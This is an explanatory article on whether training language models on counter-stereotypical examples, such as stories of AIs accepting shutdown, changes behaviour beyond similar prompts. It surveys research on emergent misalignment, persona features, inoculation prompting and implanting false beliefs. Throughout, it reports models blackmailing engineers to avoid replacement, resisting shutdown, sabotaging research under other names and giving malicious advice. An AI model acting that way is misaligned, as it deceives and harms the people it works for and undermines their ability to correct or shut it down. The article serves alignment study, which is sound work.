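# Whether counter-stereotypical training examples change model behaviour beyond the prompts they resemble

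## What counter-stereotypical examples are and what would count as a general change

Large language models learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, and they also learn the stereotypes in it, such as the robot that turns on its makers or the nurse who is always a woman. Some developers try to weaken these associations by training models on counter-stereotypical examples, which are texts where an AI or a member of a social group acts against the stereotype. It is an open question whether this training changes a model's behaviour in general or only its output on prompts that resemble the examples. The answer matters because developers can write examples for only a small fraction of the situations in which a model will be used.

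A developer might train a model on several thousand short stories in which an AI learns that its operators are about to switch it off and accepts the decision. Afterwards, the model may write stories about kinder robots. It may also answer differently when a user asks whether an AI should ever resist shutdown, or act differently while using tools, such as when it manages a company's email and finds a message about its own replacement. The developer could observe any one of these changes without the others.

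Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe a closely related experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, then tested it with honeypot evaluations, staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. The model misbehaved less often after this training, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

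### The two stereotypes

*Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), defines a stereotype as a recurrent association, social in origin, that assigns fixed traits to people because of their group. One of its examples is "Older employees struggle with technology". A stereotype in this sense is a belief, which sociologists distinguish from prejudice (a feeling) and discrimination (conduct).

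Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, break a stereotype into four parts: a target group, a relation, an attribute, and the community that holds the belief. They include the community because societies can stereotype the same group differently. They define an anti-stereotype as a generalisation that a society never expects of a group, such as "football players are weak". This is still a claim about the whole group, whereas a counter-stereotypical training example usually claims much less. A story about a female bricklayer describes one person, and any weakening of the general association has to come from many such examples together.

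Shejole and Bhattacharyya also distinguish a stereotype from stereotypical bias, which is the use of a stereotype to judge a particular person. A model could improve on one but not the other, for example if it stopped producing insulting sentences about older employees but still ranked older applicants lower.

The stereotype of the treacherous AI fits the same four-part scheme. The target is AI systems, the relation and attribute are something like "resist shutdown" or "deceive their makers", and the community is the public that reads and watches modern science fiction. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, name the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as bad role models in the training text. They add that comfort with shutdown seldom appears in fiction. This stereotype differs from stereotypes about people in one important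 way, because a model answering as an AI assistant plays a member of the stereotyped group, whereas with nurses or older workers it describes and judges others.

A model learns both stereotypes in the same way. It is trained to predict the next words in a text, and every regularity it learns makes its predictions more accurate, whether that is a rule of grammar, a fact of geography or a prejudice. The effect is older than chat assistants. Shejole and Bhattacharyya recount that in 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender stereotypes in numerical representations of words that a program had learned from Google News articles.

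The most direct evidence on the stereotype of the treacherous AI comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained one language model from scratch on ordinary web text and another on the same text without documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human intelligences in a bad light. The removed documents made up 9.3% of the main training text. They then asked both models to choose between an action in line with the developers' wishes and one that served the AI's own power or survival. On questions drawn from articles, blog posts and similar sources, the model trained on ordinary text chose the self-serving action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model. The models were small, and training was too expensive to repeat.

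Some people doubt that the effect matters much. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner calls the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. A science-fiction writer who commented on the article argued that real AIs, like fictional ones, misbehave because staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal. If that is right, kinder stories would do little. An observation from Marks and colleagues counts against this as a full explanation. They started a reply for the model Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal that it should not reveal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock goal of AI-takeover stories. Self-preservation doesn't explain why the model named paperclips, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible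 that Claude's later training encouraged that goal. Resistance to shutdown is harder to attribute to either stories or self-preservation, since both explanations predict it.

### Kinds of training data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast collection of documents. Developers also measure training data in tokens. Tice and colleagues pretrained each of their models on 500 billion tokens, while the first set of AI stories that Kutasov and colleagues used contained 14 million. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. Given the opening of a ghost story, for example, it continues the story. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, mostly by using dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

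Counter-stereotypical examples can enter this process in three forms. The samples below are invented, and all deal with an AI that accepts its replacement.

| Kind of data | What the model learns from | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic document | Plain text, every word of which the model learns to predict | At noon the operators told the harbour system that they would switch it off at six. It spent the afternoon writing notes for its successor. |
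| Demonstration | A request together with a reply to imitate | A user announces that a newer model takes over tonight and asks for handover notes. The reply to imitate lists every open job and wishes the team well. |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | A request and a scoring rule, with no reply supplied | A user makes the same request for handover notes. The rule gives one point for complete notes and none for stalling. |

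Synthetic documents are machine-written articles, reports or stories. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) distinguish them from chat data by their lack of user-and-assistant formatting. When a model is trained on them between pretraining and post-training, researchers call it midtraining. They hope it will affect behaviour more widely. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used such documents to instil compassion for animals, starts from the hypothesis that values learned from documents carry over to unfamiliar settings better than values learned from chat examples.

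Kutasov and colleagues publish a long, detailed demonstration in which a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why people with knowledge of the grid should set it, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. The user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises, so even a demonstration of good judgement can differ a good deal from a test in which the model itself must act.

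In RL, the model produces its own replies rather than learning from example answers in the data. A person or a program scores the replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on the scoring rule and on which replies it happens to produce.

### A scale of distance

A test result means little unless we know how closely the test resembles the training examples. The table shows five steps of increasing distance from those examples, both for the shutdown stories and for a parallel set of stories about female engineers.

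| Step | After stories of an AI that accepts shutdown | After stories about female engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Same template, new details | Another shutdown story, on a ferry instead of in a hospital | Another story about a female engineer, at a different firm |
| Same format, new topic | A story about an AI that could read its users' private letters | A story about a male nurse |
| New format | A multiple-choice question about what a fictional AI does when its operators want to replace it | A multiple-choice question about which character in a short scene is the engineer |
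| New genre | Factual advice to a company that is drafting a shutdown procedure | A reference letter for a real applicant |
| Action in place of talk | An email task with tools, in which the model could blackmail the engineer who plans to replace it | A hiring task with tools, in which the model sorts applications and sends invitations |

Format means the structure of the prompt and the answer, and genre means the kind of writing and its purpose. In the opening case, stories with kinder robots fall under the first two steps, changed answers about AI under the next two, and changed behaviour when using tools under the last. Near tests are towards the top of the table and far tests are towards the bottom.

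Distance depends on both the test and the training data, so the same test can be near for one model and far for another. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on tens of thousands of scenarios built much like their honeypots. For those models, the blackmail test differed from training in little more than its details. For the models trained on stories, the format and genre were also new, and the models had to act rather than narrate. The type of training data isn't enough to establish the distance either, because documents can describe the behaviour being tested. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about a set of rules, and many of the documents described models obeying the rules. For two rules that later training never illustrated, they replaced those descriptions with general prose, and the documents then helped less with those rules. Part of the original benefit had therefore come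 from descriptions of the same behaviour that was tested.

Topic and format can also vary separately. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of their test questions, but none for another 1,503 drawn from textbooks. All the questions were multiple choice, while the documents were articles, stories, transcripts and similar texts, so both groups of questions test a new format. Only the second group adds scenarios that no document was written to match. Neither group tests tool use, which Tice and colleagues acknowledge their small models could not handle. They describe their results as measures of propensity rather than execution.

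Changes in what a model says and changes in what it does should be assessed separately, because one can occur without the other. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules even when a cheaper crew is available. They then taught it the dispatching task with 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, 2% of the task examples put profit ahead of the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. Yet in ordinary conversation both versions showed about the same knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about equally often, so an interview would have missed the difference. Cignarella and colleagues note that people who consciously reject a stereotype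 can also still show bias in what they do, and cite research in which medical professionals often offered Black patients less pain relief than white patients who reported similar pain.

### Three possible outcomes

Training on counter-stereotypical examples might produce only a response tied to familiar prompts. The model would then write gentler robot stories because it has learned how such stories go, and the effect would fade in tests further down the table. At the other extreme, the training might change the model's general disposition, meaning a tendency that appears across topics, formats and genres, in what the model does as well as what it says, without any reminder of the training examples. A leading proposal for why narrow training could have such a broad effect is that it shifts the whole character, or persona, that the model plays.

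A change can also fall between these extremes and appear only in some contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Conditional misalignment*, though they used harmful training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about boredom on a fishing trip. Neither prompt concerned recipes, so the bad behaviour had spread well beyond the training task, but only to prompts related to the sea or fishing. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and reserve "unconditional" for misbehaviour that appears without such cues. Good behaviour could be conditional in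 the same way, although their experiments do not test that.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change a model's answer. Kutasov and colleagues studied models trained on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. They found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

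How widely a change spreads is a poor measure of success on its own, because the change can also reach contexts where it does harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on well-behaved examples can cause misbehaviour in particular other domains where the same behaviour is inappropriate, and that general safety tests miss it. For instance, a model trained to accept every shutdown order might obey one from an intruder with a stolen password.

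The intermediate outcome may apply even to the opening case. By the table, a blackmail scenario with email tools is as far from a short story as a test can be. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and reverts to the behaviour that pretraining made likely for an AI in such a plot. If so, the scenario and the stories share a strong cue, and better conduct in the scenario could reflect a change in how the model predicts AIs will behave in dramas, rather than a disposition that also applies in routine office work.

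## Why training on one kind of prompt can affect others

A language model answers every prompt using the same weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. When a developer trains the model on a text, an algorithm calculates the probability the model assigns to each successive word, then shifts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. Many of these weights also help produce answers to unrelated prompts, so training on a story about a harbour AI can change what the model does with an office email account.

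Training on one example can affect a model's answers to other prompts because the same weights produce them all, but this doesn't tell us how those answers will change. Many different adjustments to the weights would make the same story more probable, and each would change other answers differently. One adjustment might make the model portray AIs as cooperative in every context, while another might affect only stories set in harbours.

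### From one example to a persona

Marks and colleagues propose that training usually changes a model's behaviour by changing the character it plays, an idea they call the persona selection model. A model learns a large range of personas in pretraining, because predicting human writing requires predicting what different people and fictional characters would say and do. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which answers users.

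In Marks and colleagues' formal account, the model holds something like a probability for each of many possible Assistants, such as a helpful one, a rude one or a manipulative one. Each training example serves as evidence, raising the probability of Assistants that would have given its reply and lowering the probability of those that would have replied differently. The model then responds to new prompts using these revised probabilities and any hints in the prompt.

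The calculation follows Bayes' rule. For a persona h, a prompt x and a reply y,

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

A persona's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that the persona would give this reply to this prompt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model assigns equal probability to an AI character being cooperative or treacherous. It then trains on a story in which the AI accepts shutdown. A cooperative character would accept shutdown 90% of the time, and a treacherous one, biding its time, 30%. The story raises the probability of the cooperative character from 50% to 75%, and five such stories raise it above 99%. Now suppose that the cooperative character would commit blackmail in 2% of email scenarios and the treacherous one in 60%. The model's overall blackmail rate starts at 31%, falls to 16.5% after one story and reaches about 2%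 after five, although no story mentioned email or blackmail.

Real training only resembles this calculation. Marks and colleagues find that the evidence doesn't quite support the strict claim that fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small dataset) amounts to such an update.

The best behavioural support comes from cases where training changes traits that no example showed. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then also expressed a desire to harm people. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues point out that someone who slips security holes into a client's program is more likely than other people to be malicious in general. They also cite a case where the trained answers and the changed answers had little in common except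 the sort of person who would give both. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states.

### Why the change may stay local

The same training data also fits a much narrower lesson, such as "in stories about shutdown, the AI accepts it". The training stories are equally likely whether the AI character is kind everywhere or is kind in stories about shutdown and treacherous elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, they don't change the ratio between the probabilities of these two characters, however many stories are used. The outcome depends on which character was more probable under the model before training, and on which change the training algorithm reaches more easily.

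Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and worked with Dubiński on the poisoned recipes, argued in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast that an assistant that is malicious about Python code and ethical about everything else would have a very odd personality, which no person in the pretraining text would share. He therefore considers a generally bad assistant the more probable result of training on malicious code. He added that researchers have no full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific, almost memorised behaviour.

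This argument is weaker for stories about kind AIs. How a character behaves in fiction often depends on the genre, and the same novelist may write gentle robots for children and murderous ones for adults. Such books in the training data would make "AIs are kind in this sort of story" an ordinary pattern, so the narrow lesson starts with a much higher probability than it does for insecure code.

The two accounts lead to different predictions:

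| Test | If training changed a persona | If the model learned a rule for one kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar prompts, same character | Behaviour changes there too | The change fades as the prompts become less similar |
| Traits that no example showed | Traits that usually go with the trained one also change | Other traits stay as they were |
| Familiar format, different character | The change weakens | The change remains |
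| A constant phrase in every training prompt, left out of the test | Spread falls only if the phrase accounts for the behaviour | Any distinctive phrase can serve as the cue |

### Persona features inside a model

If training works through personas, researchers should be able to find them in the model's internal activity. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for them at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first produced emergent misalignment with bad advice in eight fields besides code, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 user requests with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong replies, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each version. They then asked the models 44 questions that might draw out malicious or unethical answers. Only the models trained on wrong advice gave such answers. When asked for quick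 ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable pattern in text. They trained it on the activity in GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed pretraining text, which yielded 2.1 million features. They then compared each feature's average activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.

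To test whether the features cause misalignment or only increase alongside it, Wang and colleagues added each one to the activity of the original GPT-4o. They selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour. The most powerful of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the set they examined.

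This is strong evidence that emergent misalignment uses characters the model had already learned in pretraining. A reinforcement learning experiment also supports this. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned, even though a score contains far less information than a written example. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad character is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

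The method somewhat favours this conclusion, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining text is best suited to finding features from pretraining. Individual features also explain only part of the behaviour, because different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature.

The experiment closest to counter-stereotypical training repaired a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues had made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned it on correct code, and report that 200 benign samples fully suppressed the misalignment. In one run, about 120 samples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same number of training steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%.

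The repaired model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another field had largely removed the malicious behaviour but did less to remove the original coding habit, so general and local learning seem to coexist in the same model. The repair was also less complete than it appeared from the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on 10,000 benign examples and then asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 0.41% of the answers were still misaligned, ten times the rate without that cue.

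GPT-4o had recently been a well-behaved assistant, and the 200 benign samples returned it to a persona that long post-training had already made probable. The result therefore does not show that 200 good examples can give any model a good character. Stories about AIs that welcome their own replacement, by contrast, have to strengthen a character that pretraining text rarely contains. Evans expects narrow training on ethical behaviour to spread as well, but he notes that developers want one particular kind of good character, while almost any departure from it counts as misalignment.

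### Changing the AI's name

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model's good behaviour depends on the character it is playing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied whether the AI was named Claude or had a randomly chosen name. The model misbehaved clearly more often under the other names, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

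Kutasov and colleagues trace this to a gap in the model's training. Most of the data meant to make Claude 4 models helpful and harmless was ordinary chat without tools. They suggest that when the model has tools, it partly detaches from the Claude character and reverts to the way AIs behave in dramatic stories, and that giving the model a different name makes this easier.

The result counts against a rule tied only to format, because the type of scenario was the same under every name. But it doesn't show whether the model learned a persona or a rule tied to a word. Claude's training text contains many examples of good behaviour by an assistant called Claude, so the model could have learned to behave well after reading that name without connecting it to a set of traits. A sharper test would describe Claude's character without the name, or give the name to an AI with a different history and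 purpose. The high rate under the name Claude also means that good behaviour learned in chats had not fully carried over to tool use, even when the character stayed the same.

### Inoculation prompting

Researchers can also change how widely a model applies what it learns without changing the example replies. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it for testing. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with school maths problems whose answers are all in Spanish and capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers also uses Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. To teach only the capitals, the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, during training.

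In a version with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the training prompts asked for either Spanish or capitals. When they had asked for Spanish, the model later answered in capitalised English 35% of the time under a general instruction to be helpful, and 75% of the time when the instruction also asked it to be concise. When they had asked for capitals, it answered in ordinary Spanish 100% and 96% of the time, respectively. Without inoculation, the model almost always answered in capitalised Spanish, and neither trait appeared alone in more than 3% of answers.

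The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause it: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three cases, adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training removed most of the broad misalignment. The narrow habits remained, so the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the prompt.

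Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the training examples are to the model. Training pushes a model towards a word less strongly when the model already gives that word a high probability. If p is the probability of the correct next word, the push on that word's score is proportional to 1 − p. An instruction that raises p from 1% to 90% therefore cuts the push to about a tenth. Because the model can already produce the behaviour when instructed to, training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general.

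Several results support this explanation:

- Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate study with the same short title, tested four fine-tuning tasks. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, though the relationship was noisy. Irrelevant changes to the prompt had a much smaller effect.
- Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then fine-tuned it on German answers. With "You are Alice" in the training prompts, the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. With a general prompt about being helpful, German spread to Bob as well. The Alice prompt also failed if the model had not first learned that Alice speaks German.
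- Dubiński and colleagues inoculated two models against lying, using training replies that ranged from typical to untypical of the model in question. The more surprising the replies were, the more misalignment came back when they later used prompts related to the training.

Marks and colleagues give a slightly different explanation. They argue that insecure code is evidence of malice when nobody asked for it, but only evidence of following instructions when someone did. They compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully. In this explanation the prompt changes what the model learns, while in the previous one it mainly reduces how much the model learns. The two explanations usually predict the same result, because a prompt that explains a reply also makes it more probable.

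A placebo test separates the persona account from the simplest local one, in which a model readily ties new behaviour to whatever phrase accompanies it. Tan and colleagues added a prompt to every insecure code example. In one run the prompt closely resembled a working inoculation but did not mention faulty code, and in another it was a meaningless string of characters. If the simplest local account were right, either prompt would have kept the misalignment local, but neither did. The model did learn to use a meaningless string as a cue when half of the training examples contained the string and insecure code, and the other half contained neither. Local learning therefore seems to need more than an accompanying phrase, perhaps a contrast in the data or a prompt that already explains the reply.

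Counter-stereotypical demonstrations often include a prompt that requests the behaviour. If a user asks for a story about a robot that helps its makers and the assistant writes one, the request fully explains why the robot is kind. A treacherous assistant could have written the same story, so the example is weak evidence about the assistant's character. A story in plain text, with no request before it, lacks that explanation, so training on it should change the model more. This is an extrapolation, because the inoculation experiments involved harmful or neutral habits, but it suggests that developers should be careful about requests that spell out the good behaviour.

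Inoculation can also leave the unwanted trait in place for prompts that resemble the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those 90 questions. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. On general questions, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but adding the instruction at test time raised them to 13%.

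The boundaries that models learn this way only loosely follow the meaning of the prompt. Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented word for a quarantine setting. After models were fine-tuned on risky advice under prompts containing the word, negating the prompt often still brought out misaligned behaviour. So did English synonyms for the word, although the effect varied widely in strength between training runs.

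*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such cases. It finds that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce internal activity in the model closer to that produced by the training prompt. Similarity in wording alone was a poorer guide. A test can therefore look very different from the training examples to a human reader yet produce similar internal activity, which is a problem for any scale of distance based on format and genre.

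### What the persona account leaves unexplained

The persona account can fit almost any result after the fact. Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant need not be one consistent character, because each prompt shifts the probabilities among many. Good behaviour in every context would then show a general change of persona, and good behaviour only in stories would show a persona that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues call the latter "conditional personas". Using the account to predict results would require an independent estimate of the probability a model assigns to each character before training, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to obtain one.

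Identical answers can also come from different internal changes. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn that Alice lies about the Olympics, which might make her less honest elsewhere. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the topic comes up. Bob's denial would be true, so honesty on other topics would be unaffected. Similarly, training on examples of kind AIs could improve the usual Assistant, or it could teach the model to switch to a kinder character when a prompt resembles the examples.

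Training can affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave each side about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected the model's predictions about the coin, and Marks and colleagues list several explanations without choosing between them. They also cite research that found a small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, that exist only after post-training, so characters from pretraining can't account for everything a model learns.

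The persona account is harder to apply to stereotypes about people, because the Assistant doesn't belong to the group in the examples. It can still apply if the model infers an author who doesn't associate trades with gender, and the Assistant then becomes more like that author. But a single story about a female bricklayer is weak evidence of its author's views, since writers of every opinion sometimes create unusual characters. The experiments on persona features and inoculation tested how the Assistant itself behaves, and they don't settle whether examples about other people can change its behaviour in this way.

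## How to tell a general change from a learned surface response

When a model misbehaves less often after training on stories about well-behaved AIs, its general disposition may have changed. Alternatively, the test may resemble the stories, any extra training might have had the same effect, or the model may have behaved better because it detected the test. Researchers rule out these other explanations one at a time by comparing the trained model with other models or with itself under different conditions.

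### Near and far tests on the same model

The simplest comparison is to give one trained model both a near test and a far test. If its behaviour improves only on the near test, it has probably learned a response to familiar prompts. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on prompts very similar to their blackmail test. The model blackmailed much less often but did no better on an automated assessment of its conduct that they had kept out of training.

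The near and far tests should start from similar rates of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 40% of near scenarios but only 5% of far ones, its rate can fall by up to 40 points on the near test but only 5 on the far test, so a smaller drop on the far test wouldn't show that the change was local.

A test in a new format may also be closer to the training data than it seems. A model trained by Tice and colleagues could answer their article-based questions by recalling what the AI did in a matching training document, so their textbook questions are better evidence that a change has spread beyond the training examples.

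### Matched baselines and opposite-content controls

An improvement on a far test may have nothing to do with the stories. Further training of any kind can change how often a model refuses requests or how well it uses tools. For example, a model that can no longer operate an email program can't send a blackmail email. Researchers can check for this by training a baseline model on the same amount of unrelated text, with the same settings and number of steps. If the baseline improves as much as the story-trained model, the stories had no effect beyond that of the extra training.

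A change in behaviour could also come from the stories' topic rather than their message. Training on thousands of stories about shutdown might make a model more careful about shutdown even if the AIs in those stories resist it. An opposite-content control tests this by training another copy of the model on matching stories with the reverse message. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* applies this method to documents about AI conduct.

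Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used a particularly thorough version of this design in *Social Priors* to test whether descriptions of AI users affect how a model treats people. They generated documents in sets of four from 1,625 realistic scenarios of AI use. The documents in each set shared a task, setting and genre, but gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or simply finishing the task. In one set, for example, researchers used literature reviews to make findings accessible to peers and practitioners in one version and to mislead funders in another. Kumar and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 12,358 documents of each kind.

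The models later played a trust game. Each model started with $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player could return some of it. When they had no information about a person's past, models that had read about helpful users sent that person more than models that had read about exploitative users did. But both groups sent more than the original model. Comparing the first group only with the original would therefore have attributed its whole increase to the message about helpful users, even though the opposite message also produced a smaller increase.

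The difference between the two trained groups combines the effects of the good and bad messages, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. If a model misbehaves 34% of the time after good stories and 46% after bad ones, but the matched baseline is 40%, the good stories account for only half of the 12-point gap. Both messages seem to have changed the behaviour of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a second model tested by Kumar and colleagues. It sent an unfamiliar person $2.30 before training, $3.40 after documents about helpful users and $1.10 after documents about exploitative ones.

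### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model on stories about AIs that accept shutdown. Misbehaviour then falls from 40% to 10% on 200 trials of a near test, and from 40% to 34% on 200 trials of a far test. The improvement is 30 points on the near test and 6 on the far test, so a fifth of the near-test improvement transfers.

The developer also trains a second copy of the original model on matching stories in which the AI resists shutdown. This copy misbehaves on 33% of the far trials. Since training on the opposite message reduced misbehaviour at least as much, the whole 6-point drop could come from the topic or the extra training rather than the message.

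The 6-point gain is also uncertain because each model faced only 200 trials. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of misbehaviour and n is the number of trials per model, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.34 × 0.66/200) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so the true effect on the far test could be anything from a 15-point fall in misbehaviour to a 3-point rise. The share of the gain that transfers could then be anywhere from nothing to about half. The near gain of 30 points has a standard error of 4 and isn't in doubt.

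The comparison with the opposite-content model is just as imprecise. The acceptance stories did 1 point worse than the resistance stories, again with a standard error of about 5 points, so the true difference might be anywhere from 8 points better to 10 points worse. The developer has no evidence that the message worked on the far test, but can't conclude that it failed either. With 2,000 trials per model, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, and a 6-point gain would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

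Results can vary between training runs, and more trials on the same model would not reveal by how much. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against the Hitler persona, they repeated the training with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers. The developer in the example therefore needs several training runs for each set of stories, and should compare the averages of the runs instead of pooling all the answers as if they came from one model.

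### Reciting a principle and acting on it

A model trained on documents about accepting shutdown may be able to explain why AIs should accept it without doing so itself. Baines and colleagues found this gap in their ship-dispatching models, and Kumar and colleagues found a similar one in trust games. After seeing a record of ten generous exchanges by a user of AI assistants, models trained on documents about helpful users sent that user about $8.60, while those trained on documents about exploitative users sent $3.70. When asked how much they would get back if they sent the full $10, both groups expected about $15, so asking only about expectations would have missed the difference in behaviour.

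Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a set of tests for what they call belief depth, meaning how closely a fact implanted by training behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, one fact at a time. For each fact they used 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One of the facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They looked for three properties:

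- **Generality:** The model should use the fact when it is relevant, even if the question doesn't mention it. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.
- **Robustness:** The model should keep the belief under challenge. The researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.
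- **Internal representations:** The model's internal activity should treat the fact as true. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones by this activity, then applied it to the implanted fact.

Document training did well on all three properties for most facts that didn't contradict basic knowledge. Stating the false fact in a system prompt also led the model to use it in practical tasks, but the model often abandoned the belief when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained on documents to believe whatever facts the prompt supplies. These models held the beliefs more firmly than models that were only prompted, but still abandoned them in long arguments.

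Training instilled claims less deeply when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing the model only on physics problems would have overstated how deeply it held the belief.

The probe results also depended on how strict the test was. In a harder version, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted facts. These probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented events from after the model's pretraining ended. They warn that detecting a false fact this way doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because a probe can pick up on quirks of synthetic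 text. For example, their documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

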